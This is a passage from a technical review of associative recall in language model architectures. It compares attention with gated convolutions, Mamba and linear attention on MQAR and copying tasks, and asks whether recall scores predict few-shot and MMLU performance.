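Arora and colleagues trained 17 models of five designs, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a public collection of text called the Pile. The best gated convolutions trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. To find the source of the gap, the researchers examined tokens that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model can learn those without using the earlier text.

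These recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. The difference was greatest for the pairs that were rarest in training. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43.

The table shows the perplexity of the models with about 360 million parameters. The long convolution has no gates.

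| Design | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Reported share of gap due to recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| Long convolution | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 | 40.5 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 65.8 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98.2 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100.0 |

The share in the last column is the part of the gap that would close if the model matched attention on recall tokens:

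share = (difference in loss on recall tokens × share of tokens) / overall difference in loss

H3 has a loss of 1.57 nats on recall tokens, compared with 0.69 for attention, and its overall loss is 2.34 compared with 2.25. This gives

(1.57 − 0.69) × 0.064 / (2.34 − 2.25) = 0.056 / 0.09

or about 63 per cent, which is close to the reported 65.8 given that the losses are rounded. For RWKV, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, because RWKV predicts the other tokens slightly better than attention does. For Hyena, however, it gives about 70 per cent, and rounding can't explain the difference from the reported 98.2. The average of 82 per cent is therefore best read as "most of the gap", and it conceals large differences between designs.

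An experiment with hybrid models provides more direct evidence that recall causes the gap. Arora and colleagues took a simple gated convolution with about 360 million parameters and added attention in three layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. This lowered perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, almost the same as the attention model's 9.44, and closed 85 per cent of the gap on recall tokens. When they applied attention at random positions instead, perplexity rose to 12.94. The improvement therefore came from using attention where recall was possible.

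### Why earlier recall tests missed it

Gated convolutions had passed the older artificial tests, which had one query per sequence, always at the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. The models had more dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens, so each token could have its own direction and the pairs did not need to interfere with each other. Real text has a much larger vocabulary, and a model may have to recall several things at different distances in the same passage.

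Arora and colleagues designed MQAR to include these difficulties. For example, the model might see

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, followed by the queries A, C, F, E, B

and have to answer 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. More formally, whenever a token has occurred earlier in the sequence, the model must output the token that came after it. The researchers used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens.

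Two-layer attention models solved every version of the recall task with a width of 64, meaning they kept a list of 64 numbers at each position. Gated convolutions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the sequence, so they needed a width of about 512 for a sequence of 512 tokens.

The researchers' theoretical results also show this gap. They prove that attention can solve MQAR with a number of parameters that does not depend on sequence length. For gated convolutions, they construct a solution whose parameters grow roughly in proportion to sequence length and whose number of layers grows slowly with it. If the filters can adapt to the text, a constant number of layers is enough, provided that the distances between queries and their matching keys take only a limited number of values. In the experiments, these filters also reduced the width that the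 models needed.

### How much a fixed memory can hold

Filters that adapt to the text do not remove the limit on memory. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit for any model that reads a text into a fixed memory and then has to copy it. Once the model has finished reading, everything it writes depends on the state of its memory, so it can't produce more different copies than it has states. For a random text of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols,

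probability of a perfect copy ≤ 2^(bits of memory) / D^L

There are about 2^470 possible strings of 100 letters. A model with 460 bits of memory can therefore copy fewer than one in 1,000 of them correctly, however long it trains. The memory needed to copy a text grows in proportion to its length.

A two-layer transformer, by contrast, can copy a random text with a width that grows only logarithmically with the text's length. It finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and copies the token that follows, much like an induction head that matches several tokens at once. But the transformer has no advantage in total memory, because its stored keys and values grow with the text as well.

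In practice, inputs are often far too short to reach the memory limit of an attention-free model. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They therefore also tested whether models learn to use the memory they have. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba failed almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

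The same weakness appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same data, and asked them to find a number in an invented phone book. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of similar size. The two largest models answered questions about short paragraphs about equally well, but Mamba's performance declined faster as paragraphs got longer.

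A variation of the lookup task shows that Mamba struggles because it has to remember the whole text. Normally, the model reads the text before it is given the phrase to look up. When Jelassi and colleagues gave the phrase first, Mamba matched the best transformer, even on texts much longer than those it had trained on. It then only had to remember the phrase and recognize it in the text.

#### A formula for Mamba's capacity

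Koren and colleagues calculate how large Mamba's state must be for associative recall. The state is a grid whose size depends on the state dimension N and the model's width D. For a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates or other nonlinear steps, they derive

probability of correct recall ≈ Φ(√(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

F is the number of pairs in the context and V is the vocabulary size. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The constant a is 1 for one query and about 1.25 for MQAR.

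With 16 pairs, one query and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives a success rate of about 19 per cent when N and D are both 16. The rate rises to 81 per cent when both are 32, and to over 99.9 per cent when both are 64. The transition is gradual because each extra pair adds a little noise, and the model fails only when the noise lifts a wrong token above the right one. Some of the noise cancels out, so the total grows with the square root of the number of pairs. A state can therefore hold more pairs than the example with two overlapping keys might suggest.

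High accuracy requires N × D to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also prove that no model with a fixed state can improve on this kind of growth. In their experiments, trained models followed the formula closely, and complete Mamba models fitted it after *a* was adjusted. Adding layers had the same effect as enlarging N, so doubling the number of layers halved the state dimension needed.

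Koren and colleagues kept the best of several training runs at each size, so these figures describe what a model can learn at best. They say it is not yet established whether the formula applies to language modelling, although recall also fell in pretrained Mamba-2 models as the number of facts increased.

### Having enough memory and learning to use it

The measured gap may partly reflect how hard recurrent models are to train. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* reports more than 3,000 training runs that varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Attention solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range. The four learning rates that Arora and colleagues tried could easily have missed that range.

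With finer tuning, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, so the rule that width must match sequence length does not apply to Mamba. It still applies to gated convolutions such as Hyena. A single-layer Hyena needed a width greater than the sequence length, and two-layer Hyena models remained well behind attention at small widths.

Recall also depends on the model's shape. On Jelassi and colleagues' copying task, a Mamba model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 scored zero. Doubling the number of layers raised the score to 16 per cent, while increasing the width to 1,408 instead, which gave the same number of parameters, raised it to 100 per cent. Adding layers to match a recurrent model to a transformer can therefore understate the recurrent model's ability.

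The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how easily they learn, and less in what they can express. This is convincing for the sequence lengths they tested, but it can't hold for arbitrarily long texts, because no amount of tuning can get around Jelassi and colleagues' limit. The researchers suggest that Mamba's built-in forgetting makes distant pairs hard to learn from. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule and has no such decay, trained about as reliably as attention in their single-layer experiments.

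A high MQAR score can also be misleading. In the standard test, all the pairs come at the start of the sequence. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024), You, Tang and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on this version and got 99.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 15.4 per cent when they moved the pairs to the end, and to 22.4 per cent when they scattered them through the sequence, because the model had learned to rely on the pairs' position as well as their content. A model trained on scattered pairs generalized better, with accuracy between 78 and 91 per cent on all three versions.

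In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how much of its memory a model uses. They write a layer's computation as a table showing how strongly each input affects each output. They then take the part of the table that links inputs before a given position to outputs from that position on, and count the independent patterns in it to get the layer's effective size. If a layer has room for 64 numbers but the past affects the future in only ten independent ways, a memory of ten numbers would be enough. Across many models trained on MQAR, accuracy was related to effective size relative to the number of pairs. Two models with equally large memories can therefore differ in recall because one leaves much of its memory unused.

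### The gap in newer models

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated Arora and colleagues' measurement with four recent forms of linear attention. All their models had about 340 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. Recall tokens made up only 1.7 per cent of this text, partly because the text and tokenization differed from those in the earlier study.

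The table shows how much each model's loss exceeded that of ordinary attention. The last column is approximate because it applies Arora and colleagues' formula to these rounded figures.

| Design | Recall tokens (nats) | Other tokens (nats) | Share of gap due to recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.18 | +0.04 | 7 |
| Gated Linear Attention | +0.22 | +0.02 | 16 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.14 | +0.01 | 20 |
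| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.12 | −0.02 | no overall gap |

Recall is still the clearest weakness of these models, but it no longer explains most of the overall gap. The difference on other tokens is small, but there are nearly 60 times as many of them as recall tokens. The 82 per cent figure therefore applies to the gated convolutions of 2023, not to attention-free models in general. Overall loss can also hide poor recall. Kimi Delta Attention, for example, predicts this text slightly better than ordinary attention but is worse at recall.

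The gap grows with distance. When the earlier pair was at least 512 tokens back, DeltaNet trailed attention by 0.46 nats and Kimi Delta Attention by 0.33. Lindqvist and Orvieto also looked at rare words that appeared a second time at such distances. The four models trailed attention by 0.52 to 0.85 nats when the token before the word was the same both times, but by only 0.02 to 0.20 when it was different. Attention's advantage thus depends largely on having an exact cue, which an induction head needs.

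All of these figures concern next-token loss. By definition, a model can predict a recall token by copying, so a gap on these tokens does not show that the model learns less from worked examples. Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX model predicted such tokens poorly but maintained its performance on abstractive tasks.

#### Questions and exact cues

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested whether the gap in loss affects answers about a document. Models with attention were clearly better at extracting facts from documents, a task in which the prompt closely resembles the document's wording. The gap was small when the models answered ordinary questions about a passage.

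Their explanation is that a question often doesn't repeat the words that come before the answer. Suppose a passage says that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen. The question "Where did Maya leave her notebook?" requires the model to understand what is being asked, whereas the prompt "her notebook in the" only requires it to continue the sentence.

They tested this by changing the answer in the passage, so that a model had to use the passage instead of what it had learned in training. With ordinary questions from a trivia collection, attention gave the changed answer 16.4 per cent of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4 per cent. When the prompt repeated the four words that came before the answer in the passage, these figures rose to 73.8 and 60.3 per cent, and attention's advantage grew from 2 percentage points to 13.5. Both models could therefore retrieve many answers that they had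 not given to the ordinary questions. Success depends only partly on literal recall, even when the answer is in the prompt.

#### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

To test whether a lack of memory explains the gap, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers directly on MQAR. With a vocabulary of 8,192, a layer could retrieve about one pair for every 32 entries in its state. The number of parameters and the arrangement of the state mattered much less. This agrees with Koren and colleagues' result that capacity grows in proportion to state size.

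They then used a state as large as that of one layer in their language models. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, a DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 and a plain linear attention layer retrieved 3,018. The language models had many such layers and contexts of only 4,096 tokens, so lack of space in the state is unlikely to be the main reason for their poor recall.

The pretrained DeltaNet made little use of this capacity. After reading a passage of 2,048 tokens, it predicted 56 per cent of the tokens correctly when the passage was repeated, compared with 95.4 per cent for attention. With 4,096 tokens, it did barely better than it would have without seeing the passage first. Further training on copying raised its accuracy at that length to 99.8 per cent, but its accuracy at predicting new text fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent, so training on copying alone is a poor remedy.

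A milder intervention, applied during the last 20 per cent of training, worked better. The researchers repeated some sentences later in the same context and gave more weight to tokens that a long context made easier to predict. On average, the four models gained 18.5 percentage points on document extraction and 5.2 on questions, while their perplexity on ordinary text rose by 2.0. At long distances, their loss on recall tokens no longer exceeded that of attention with standard training.

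Kimi Delta Attention reached 48.9 per cent on document extraction when it was given the additional recall training from the start, close to the 52.1 per cent of attention with standard training. This shows that much of the gap comes from how little practice at recall ordinary text provides. Only 1.7 per cent of tokens call for recall, and attention learns it from that amount of practice while linear attention mostly does not. Attention also improved with the additional training, so the result doesn't show that the two designs are equally good at recall.

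### Whether attention-free models use an induction circuit

A model without attention heads may still recall a pairing using the two steps of an induction circuit. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small models, using texts that each contained 32 pairs and one query. (Aryaman Arora, who led this study, is not the Simran Arora who led *Zoology*.)

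The researchers replaced the relevant key with a different token so that the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original internal state at a single position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the model answered correctly again. If restoring the state at the value's position is enough to recover the answer, the first layer must already have recorded the key there, as a previous-token head would. If only restoring the state at the query's position recovers it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.

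The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for models with a width of 256. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Design | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
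| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based use a two-layer induction circuit. Mamba and DeltaNet score nearly as well but complete the retrieval in one layer, a difference that accuracy alone would not reveal.

A single Mamba layer works in two steps. It first applies a short convolution, which normally covers four tokens, and then updates its state. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that the model could learn the task if the convolution covered two tokens, but not if it covered only the current one. The convolution therefore acts as a previous-token head, and the state does the lookup. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to some extent, the convolution carried the information about a key past its value to the next key. The researchers still call this induction, because the model first links key and value and then retrieves.

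Koren and colleagues found a similar circuit in their simplified Mamba. The convolution places each token next to the one before it, and the state stores the pair in compressed form, rather like a hash table. Removing the convolution made recall fail completely.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* reports the opposite result. Its one-layer Mamba reached 98 per cent on MQAR without the convolution and 99 per cent with it. The experiments differ in several ways, and it is unclear which difference matters. For example, Arora, Rathi and colleagues asked only one question per text, and Koren and colleagues used a simplified model. The studies agree more closely about attention. Adding a short convolution to a one-layer transformer raised its accuracy from 2 to 99 per cent, much as smeared keys allowed Olsson and colleagues' one-layer model to learn induction.

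The mechanism a model uses for recall also depends on the task. Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed a recall task in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where a model must link each person to a dish. On this task, Mamba learned to recall even without its convolution, using a two-layer circuit like that of attention. The convolution seems to offer a shortcut for adjacent tokens, but Mamba can find another solution without it when the task doesn't depend on adjacency.

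In large language models, the two kinds of architecture look more alike. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) examined how models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions by letter. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, one head gathers each answer option into the last token of its line, and a head in a later layer picks the right one. After the researchers removed most of the later layers, switching off either head reduced accuracy from 66 to about 25 per cent, which is chance.

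Bick and colleagues found the same two stages in two Mamba-based models, but the lookup was less precise and spread to neighbouring tokens. In the reduced models, Llama kept 98 per cent of its score with one second-stage head, while Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86 per cent. They attribute their disagreement with Arora, Rathi and colleagues to that group's use of shallow models and artificial tasks. One of the two Mamba-based models had learned by imitating Llama, so its similar heads are weak evidence that different architectures arrive at the same solution independently. Falcon-Mamba did not learn from Llama, so its two stages are stronger evidence.

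## Recall scores as predictors across models

Testing whether recall scores predict which models will learn best from a prompt requires comparing many models, because knowing how one model uses its recall circuit is not enough to answer the question.

### What a fair comparison needs

Model size can raise both recall and few-shot accuracy. Partial correlation corrects for this by estimating how closely the two scores would go together among models of the same size:

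partial correlation = (r_RF − r_RS × r_FS) / √((1 − r_RS²)(1 − r_FS²))

Here R is recall, F is few-shot accuracy, S is size, and r_RF is the correlation between recall and few-shot accuracy. A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Suppose recall and few-shot accuracy correlate at 0.72, but size correlates with recall at 0.8 and with few-shot accuracy at 0.9. The numerator is then 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0, so the recall score adds nothing to a linear prediction of few-shot accuracy from size. Correcting for overall loss in the same way shows whether a recall test is worth running on a model whose loss is already known.

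The few-shot tasks must not be copying tasks, or both tests will largely measure the same ability. The study also needs enough models. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models on the two measures, must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level with eight models, but only about 0.28 with 50. Finally, the models must differ in recall, and ordinary transformers often have similar recall scores.

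### Transformers with nearly identical scores

*Reading Without a Reader* compares eight small transformers. For each one, it reports the highest prefix-matching score of any head, the model's gain from context on an artificial copying task, and how much of that gain disappears without the highest-scoring head.

| Model | Highest prefix-matching score | Gain from context | Gain lost without that head |
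|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.869 | 11.40 | 1.41 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | 12.57 | −0.06 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 12.25 | 0.47 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 12.66 | 0.10 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 12.44 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.964 | 12.63 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.971 | 12.36 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.978 | 17.68 | 1.65 |

The rank correlation between the score and the gain is 0.57 (p = 0.139). If the two measures were unrelated, about 14 per cent of samples of eight models would show a correlation at least this strong. The correlation also depends heavily on the two models at the ends of the table. It falls to 0.36 without Pythia-70m, and to −0.03 without Pythia-160m as well.

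The comparison tests only whether a head's attention pattern predicts how well the model copies, because the gain comes from copying. Even a perfect correlation would therefore be little evidence about few-shot learning, and it is uncertain whether the pattern predicts copying at all. The eight models also come from just three families, and the paper acknowledges that differences between families could distort the result.

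The ablations suggest that the relationship is weak partly because a head's score describes where that head attends, while the model's copying depends on all its heads together. In five of the eight models, removing the strongest induction head changed the gain by less than 1 per cent, presumably because other heads can copy too. The effect was clearly larger than that of removing single random heads in only three models, and it stood out most in OPT-125M, which has the third-lowest score in the table.

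Scores also vary little over a wider range of sizes. Across Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, the highest induction score in each model rose slightly with size, while the average of the top 2 per cent of heads fell slightly. Larger models can therefore appear better or worse at induction depending on which summary a researcher chooses. Few-shot ability improves with size, and a nearly flat score can't account for that.

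Function-vector scores were no better as predictors, although function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. The scores showed no clear trend with model size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2, the largest of the 12 models. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the scores partly reflect how many dimensions each head has relative to the size of the model. If so, some of the difference in scores between models comes from architectural settings.

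#### How a narrow range hides a relationship

A weak correlation among models with similar scores is compatible with a strong one among models in general. If r is the correlation over the full range of models, and u is the spread of scores in the sample divided by the spread over the full range, the correlation to expect in the sample is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. If r is 0.8 and the sample covers a quarter of the full spread, the expected correlation is 0.2 / √0.4, or about 0.32. With only eight such models, the correlation would probably not be statistically significant.

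Random variation between training runs makes this worse. If two designs differ by 0.1 points in recall and repeated training runs of the same design differ by as much, the ranking of the designs is mostly due to chance.

### Small tests and loss at scale

Recall is more likely to be a useful predictor in comparisons between architectures, because attention-free designs vary much more in recall than transformers do. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) is the largest effort to connect small artificial tests with large-scale training. Poli, Thomas and colleagues tested 21 designs, each with only two blocks of layers, and also trained more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

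The test set has six tasks. One is ordinary multi-query recall. Two make recall harder, one by using keys of several tokens and the other by scattering irrelevant tokens among the pairs. The other three are copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorising a fixed dictionary during training. A design's score is its average accuracy over the tasks at several levels of difficulty. Poli and colleagues gave all the attention-free designs the same amount of memory, because a larger memory improves any design's score.

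They compared these scores with compute-optimal perplexity, the perplexity a design reaches on a fixed computing budget with the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Across successively improved versions of Hyena, a gated convolution, those with higher average scores had lower perplexity at every budget. The improvements included adding attention layers, which help with recall, and sets of specialised sub-networks, only a few of which are used for each token.

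This is good evidence that tests that take little compute can guide the refinement of one design. It is weaker evidence about recall in particular, because the main result concerns the average score on six tasks. The Hyena variants are few and closely related, and the researchers had used the tests to develop them. A second comparison covered only Mamba and a hybrid of Mamba with attention, so it can show only whether the design with the better score also has the better perplexity. Poli and colleagues say the correlation is noisier across different classes of architecture, where it would be most useful to a designer with a new idea.

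Scores on their memorisation task were saturated. The designs hardly differed on it, and their scores showed no association with perplexity at scale. Poli and colleagues name the lack of variation as a likely reason, so the result doesn't show that language models can do without memorising facts.

The ranking that recall scores are meant to predict can also change. Four designs ranked differently when trained on individual bytes instead of tokens, and on bytes the attention-free designs had lower perplexity than the transformer at every budget. A single score for each design can't predict both rankings.

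#### From loss to few-shot accuracy

Poli and colleagues did not test whether their scores predict few-shot accuracy. It might seem enough that recall predicts loss and loss predicts few-shot accuracy, but correlations do not chain together in this way. If recall correlates with low loss at 0.7, and low loss with few-shot accuracy at 0.7, the correlation between recall and few-shot accuracy can lie anywhere in the range

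0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

This runs from −0.02 to 1, so two fairly strong links are compatible with no connection between the ends.

There are also reasons to doubt the second link when models differ in design. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that state space models such as Mamba often reach a lower perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, yet do poorly at complex reasoning. Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX models are another reason for caution, since they predicted repeated text poorly but did about as well as ordinary models on abstractive tasks.

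### When most good designs pass

By 2026, the standard version of MQAR had largely stopped distinguishing between strong designs. In *VOLTIC*, Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026) trained ten two-layer models on it, and seven scored above 99.8 per cent. They also trained seven recurrent designs as language models with about 45 million parameters. These language models' average scores on eight standard reasoning and comprehension tests, given without examples, differed by only about one point.

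The table lists the same language models' scores on tests of retrieval from the prompt next to the small models' MQAR scores. In the artificial retrieval tests, the model must find values hidden in long prompts, and in the natural-text tests, it must extract facts from documents or answer questions about them. KLA and GDN-2 are recent forms of linear attention, and the table includes two versions of Mamba-3.

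| Design | Standard MQAR (%) | Artificial retrieval (%) | Natural-text retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltic-Q | 100.0 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 100.0 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Voltic-D | 99.98 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| GDN-2 | 99.85 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| KLA | 84.9 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Mamba-3, multiple inputs | 13.0 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Mamba-3, single input | 11.7 | 0.6 | 9.5 |

MQAR scores have a rank correlation of about 0.70 with artificial retrieval and about 0.34 with natural-text retrieval. With only seven designs, neither correlation is statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if MQAR mainly predicts tasks that resemble it. MQAR scores also saturate at the top of the table, where two designs with perfect scores get 15.2 and 2.0 per cent on artificial retrieval. However, the score of 15.2 varied greatly between training runs, and all these language models are too small to retrieve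 well.

Mamba-3 is the strongest evidence against using MQAR as a filter. Its two versions scored 12 to 13 per cent on MQAR but did about as well as the other designs on the eight standard tests, and better than KLA on natural text. The low MQAR scores may partly reflect the training settings, which strongly affect how recurrent models perform on this task.

Hejabi and colleagues' harder tests show how serious that problem can be. In one, the value that belongs to a key can change during the sequence, and the model must give the latest. In another, a quarter of the displayed values are wrong, and the model must work out the right one from three observations. The transformer scored about 3 per cent on both, although it solved standard MQAR. When it was trained first on a simpler version, with the same total amount of training, it recovered much of its accuracy. A designer who relied on the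 first result would have rejected the transformer, even though it is the most successful architecture in language modelling.

#### Broader sets of tests

Other researchers have moved from a single recall test to a wider set. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 designs on 16 small tasks, including multi-query recall, counting, handling brackets and tracking a changing state. Training each design on each task at three learning rates took 1,152 runs of about seven minutes each, or 134 hours on one consumer graphics card.

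Recall separated the designs in this set. Attention did best, some designs based on the delta rule came close, and most models in the same broad class as Mamba struggled. This is partly because Zuhri and colleagues made the models' memories smaller than the sequences. They also counted a sequence as correct only if the model answered all 32 queries correctly, which can reveal differences that average accuracy hides. If errors are independent, a model that answers 99 per cent of queries correctly gets all 32 right about 72 per cent of the time (0.99^32), while one that answers 99.9 per cent correctly does so about 97 per cent of the time.

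But the ranking on recall did not hold for other abilities. In one task, the model receives a series of rearrangements of five items and must report their combined effect after each step. Attention scored near zero on such tasks, while older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which were poor at recall, did far better. An architecture can look strong or weak depending on which small task a researcher chooses. Zuhri and colleagues did not test whether their 16 scores predict few-shot accuracy in language models, so their results don't show that a broader set of tasks predicts it better.

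Allen-Zhu goes further and excludes plain associative recall because small, shallow models can solve it. In one of the replacement tasks, a model is given a list of links, such as A to B and B to C, and must work out where a certain number of steps from A leads, without writing down the intermediate steps. A single step is ordinary recall, so the task tests how reliably a model can use one retrieval to start the next. If each retrieval succeeds 99 per cent of the time, eight in a row succeed about 92 per cent of the time, but if each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, eight in a row succeed about 43 per cent of the time.

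With comparable additions to both architectures, transformers managed two to four times as many steps as linear models. Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to errors that build up during compression and retrieval, since the linear models had more than enough memory. Small differences in recall could therefore matter a lot for harder tasks, even if an ordinary recall score doesn't show them.

Full language models are hard to compare because benchmark results can be noisy. Allen-Zhu found that changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could move accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A study of recall as a predictor would need several training runs of each design to keep this noise from hiding the relationship.

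### Learning from context with poor recall

If recall were a good general predictor of in-context learning, a design that fails at recall should also fail to learn most new tasks from examples. Park, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* by training transformers and Mamba models of about the same size from scratch on each of several tasks. In most tasks, the prompt contained examples of a new mathematical function, and the model had to predict the function's value for further inputs.

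Mamba matched the transformer on linear regression, which required inferring 20 hidden weights from up to 41 examples. It also matched the transformer when only three of the weights were nonzero, and when a small neural network produced the outputs. It was somewhat worse at learning decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input.

The recall task used 32 pairs of random vectors instead of tokens, and the model had to return the vector paired with each query. The transformer learned this and Mamba did not. In another task, sparse parity, the input is a list of ten numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The model has to work out from the examples which two matter. Mamba learned to do this, but the transformer did no better than guessing.

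Ranking the two designs by recall would thus put them in the wrong order for sparse parity and predict a difference in regression that did not appear. Park and colleagues conclude that nothing fundamental prevents Mamba from learning in context, apart from its difficulty with some retrieval tasks. A hybrid with both kinds of layer did well on every task.

Later work supports the part about regression. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified Mamba can learn functions whose output depends on the input only through one hidden direction, using about as many examples as a transformer needs. This result, like most of Park and colleagues', concerns models trained specifically to learn one kind of function. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) tested both simple functions and language tasks in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context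 Learning?* and found that Mamba came close to transformers on both.

Tasks that look more like language give conflicting results. Park and colleagues cite two studies of artificial languages. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used languages generated by random finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of internal states, and its current state determines which symbols can come next. Transformers learned these languages in context notably better than the more efficient designs did. Xie and colleagues (2021) used a different artificial language and found that LSTMs learned in context better than transformers did.

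Recall can plausibly help with automata, but matching a single token is often not enough. Suppose "b" leads to "c" after an "a", but to "d" after an "e". A head that looks up only "b" will find both continuations, while a head that matches the last two symbols will find only the right one. A standard MQAR score does not measure the ability to match on several symbols, because each key in the test is a single token with a single answer.

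### Recall and the format of benchmark answers

Recall can also predict scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, for a reason that has little to do with learning from examples. The model usually has to reply with the letter of the right option, so it must both know the answer and find the letter beside it in the prompt. Finding the letter is a lookup, so the exam partly tests how well the model retrieves information from the prompt, as well as what it knows.

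When Bick and colleagues disabled either of two heads in a cut-down Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU score fell from 66 per cent to chance. On other knowledge tests, which score the text of each answer instead of a letter, the same model got 39 per cent with or without the heads. Disabling a head left the model's knowledge largely intact but made it unable to give its answers as letters.

A simple calculation shows how this creates a correlation. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, finds the right letter for a share r of those, and guesses otherwise, then

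accuracy = k × r + (1 − k × r) / 4

Suppose three models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and each knows 60 per cent of the answers. The first can always find the letter that matches an answer it knows, the second can do so half the time, and the third never can. If they guess on the remaining questions, they score 70, 47.5 and 25 per cent on average. Recall scores would predict this ranking perfectly, although the models know equally much and none has learned more than the others from worked examples. The correlation would disappear if the researcher scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

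Real models show a similar pattern. Bick and colleagues examined a Mamba-based model whose layers had each been trained separately to imitate Llama's. It scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67. Restoring one of Llama's attention heads raised the MMLU score to 44 per cent, and restoring two raised it to 50. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, stopping nine attention heads from collecting information at the end of the prompt cut the MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70.

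Answering questions involves retrieval, so this is more than a fault in the benchmark. Bick and colleagues found that the same heads matter for school mathematics problems, multi-step reasoning and questions in dialogue form. But a recall score that predicts MMLU results may be predicting how well a model handles lettered options, which researchers can check by scoring the same questions with and without them.

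The accuracy of the prediction also depends on how long the models train. Bick and colleagues cite Waleffe and colleagues (2024), who found that Mamba-based models can do well on MMLU, but only after much longer training. A recall test might correctly predict that a transformer will lead after a short training run, but poorly predict how the two designs compare after the Mamba model trains longer.
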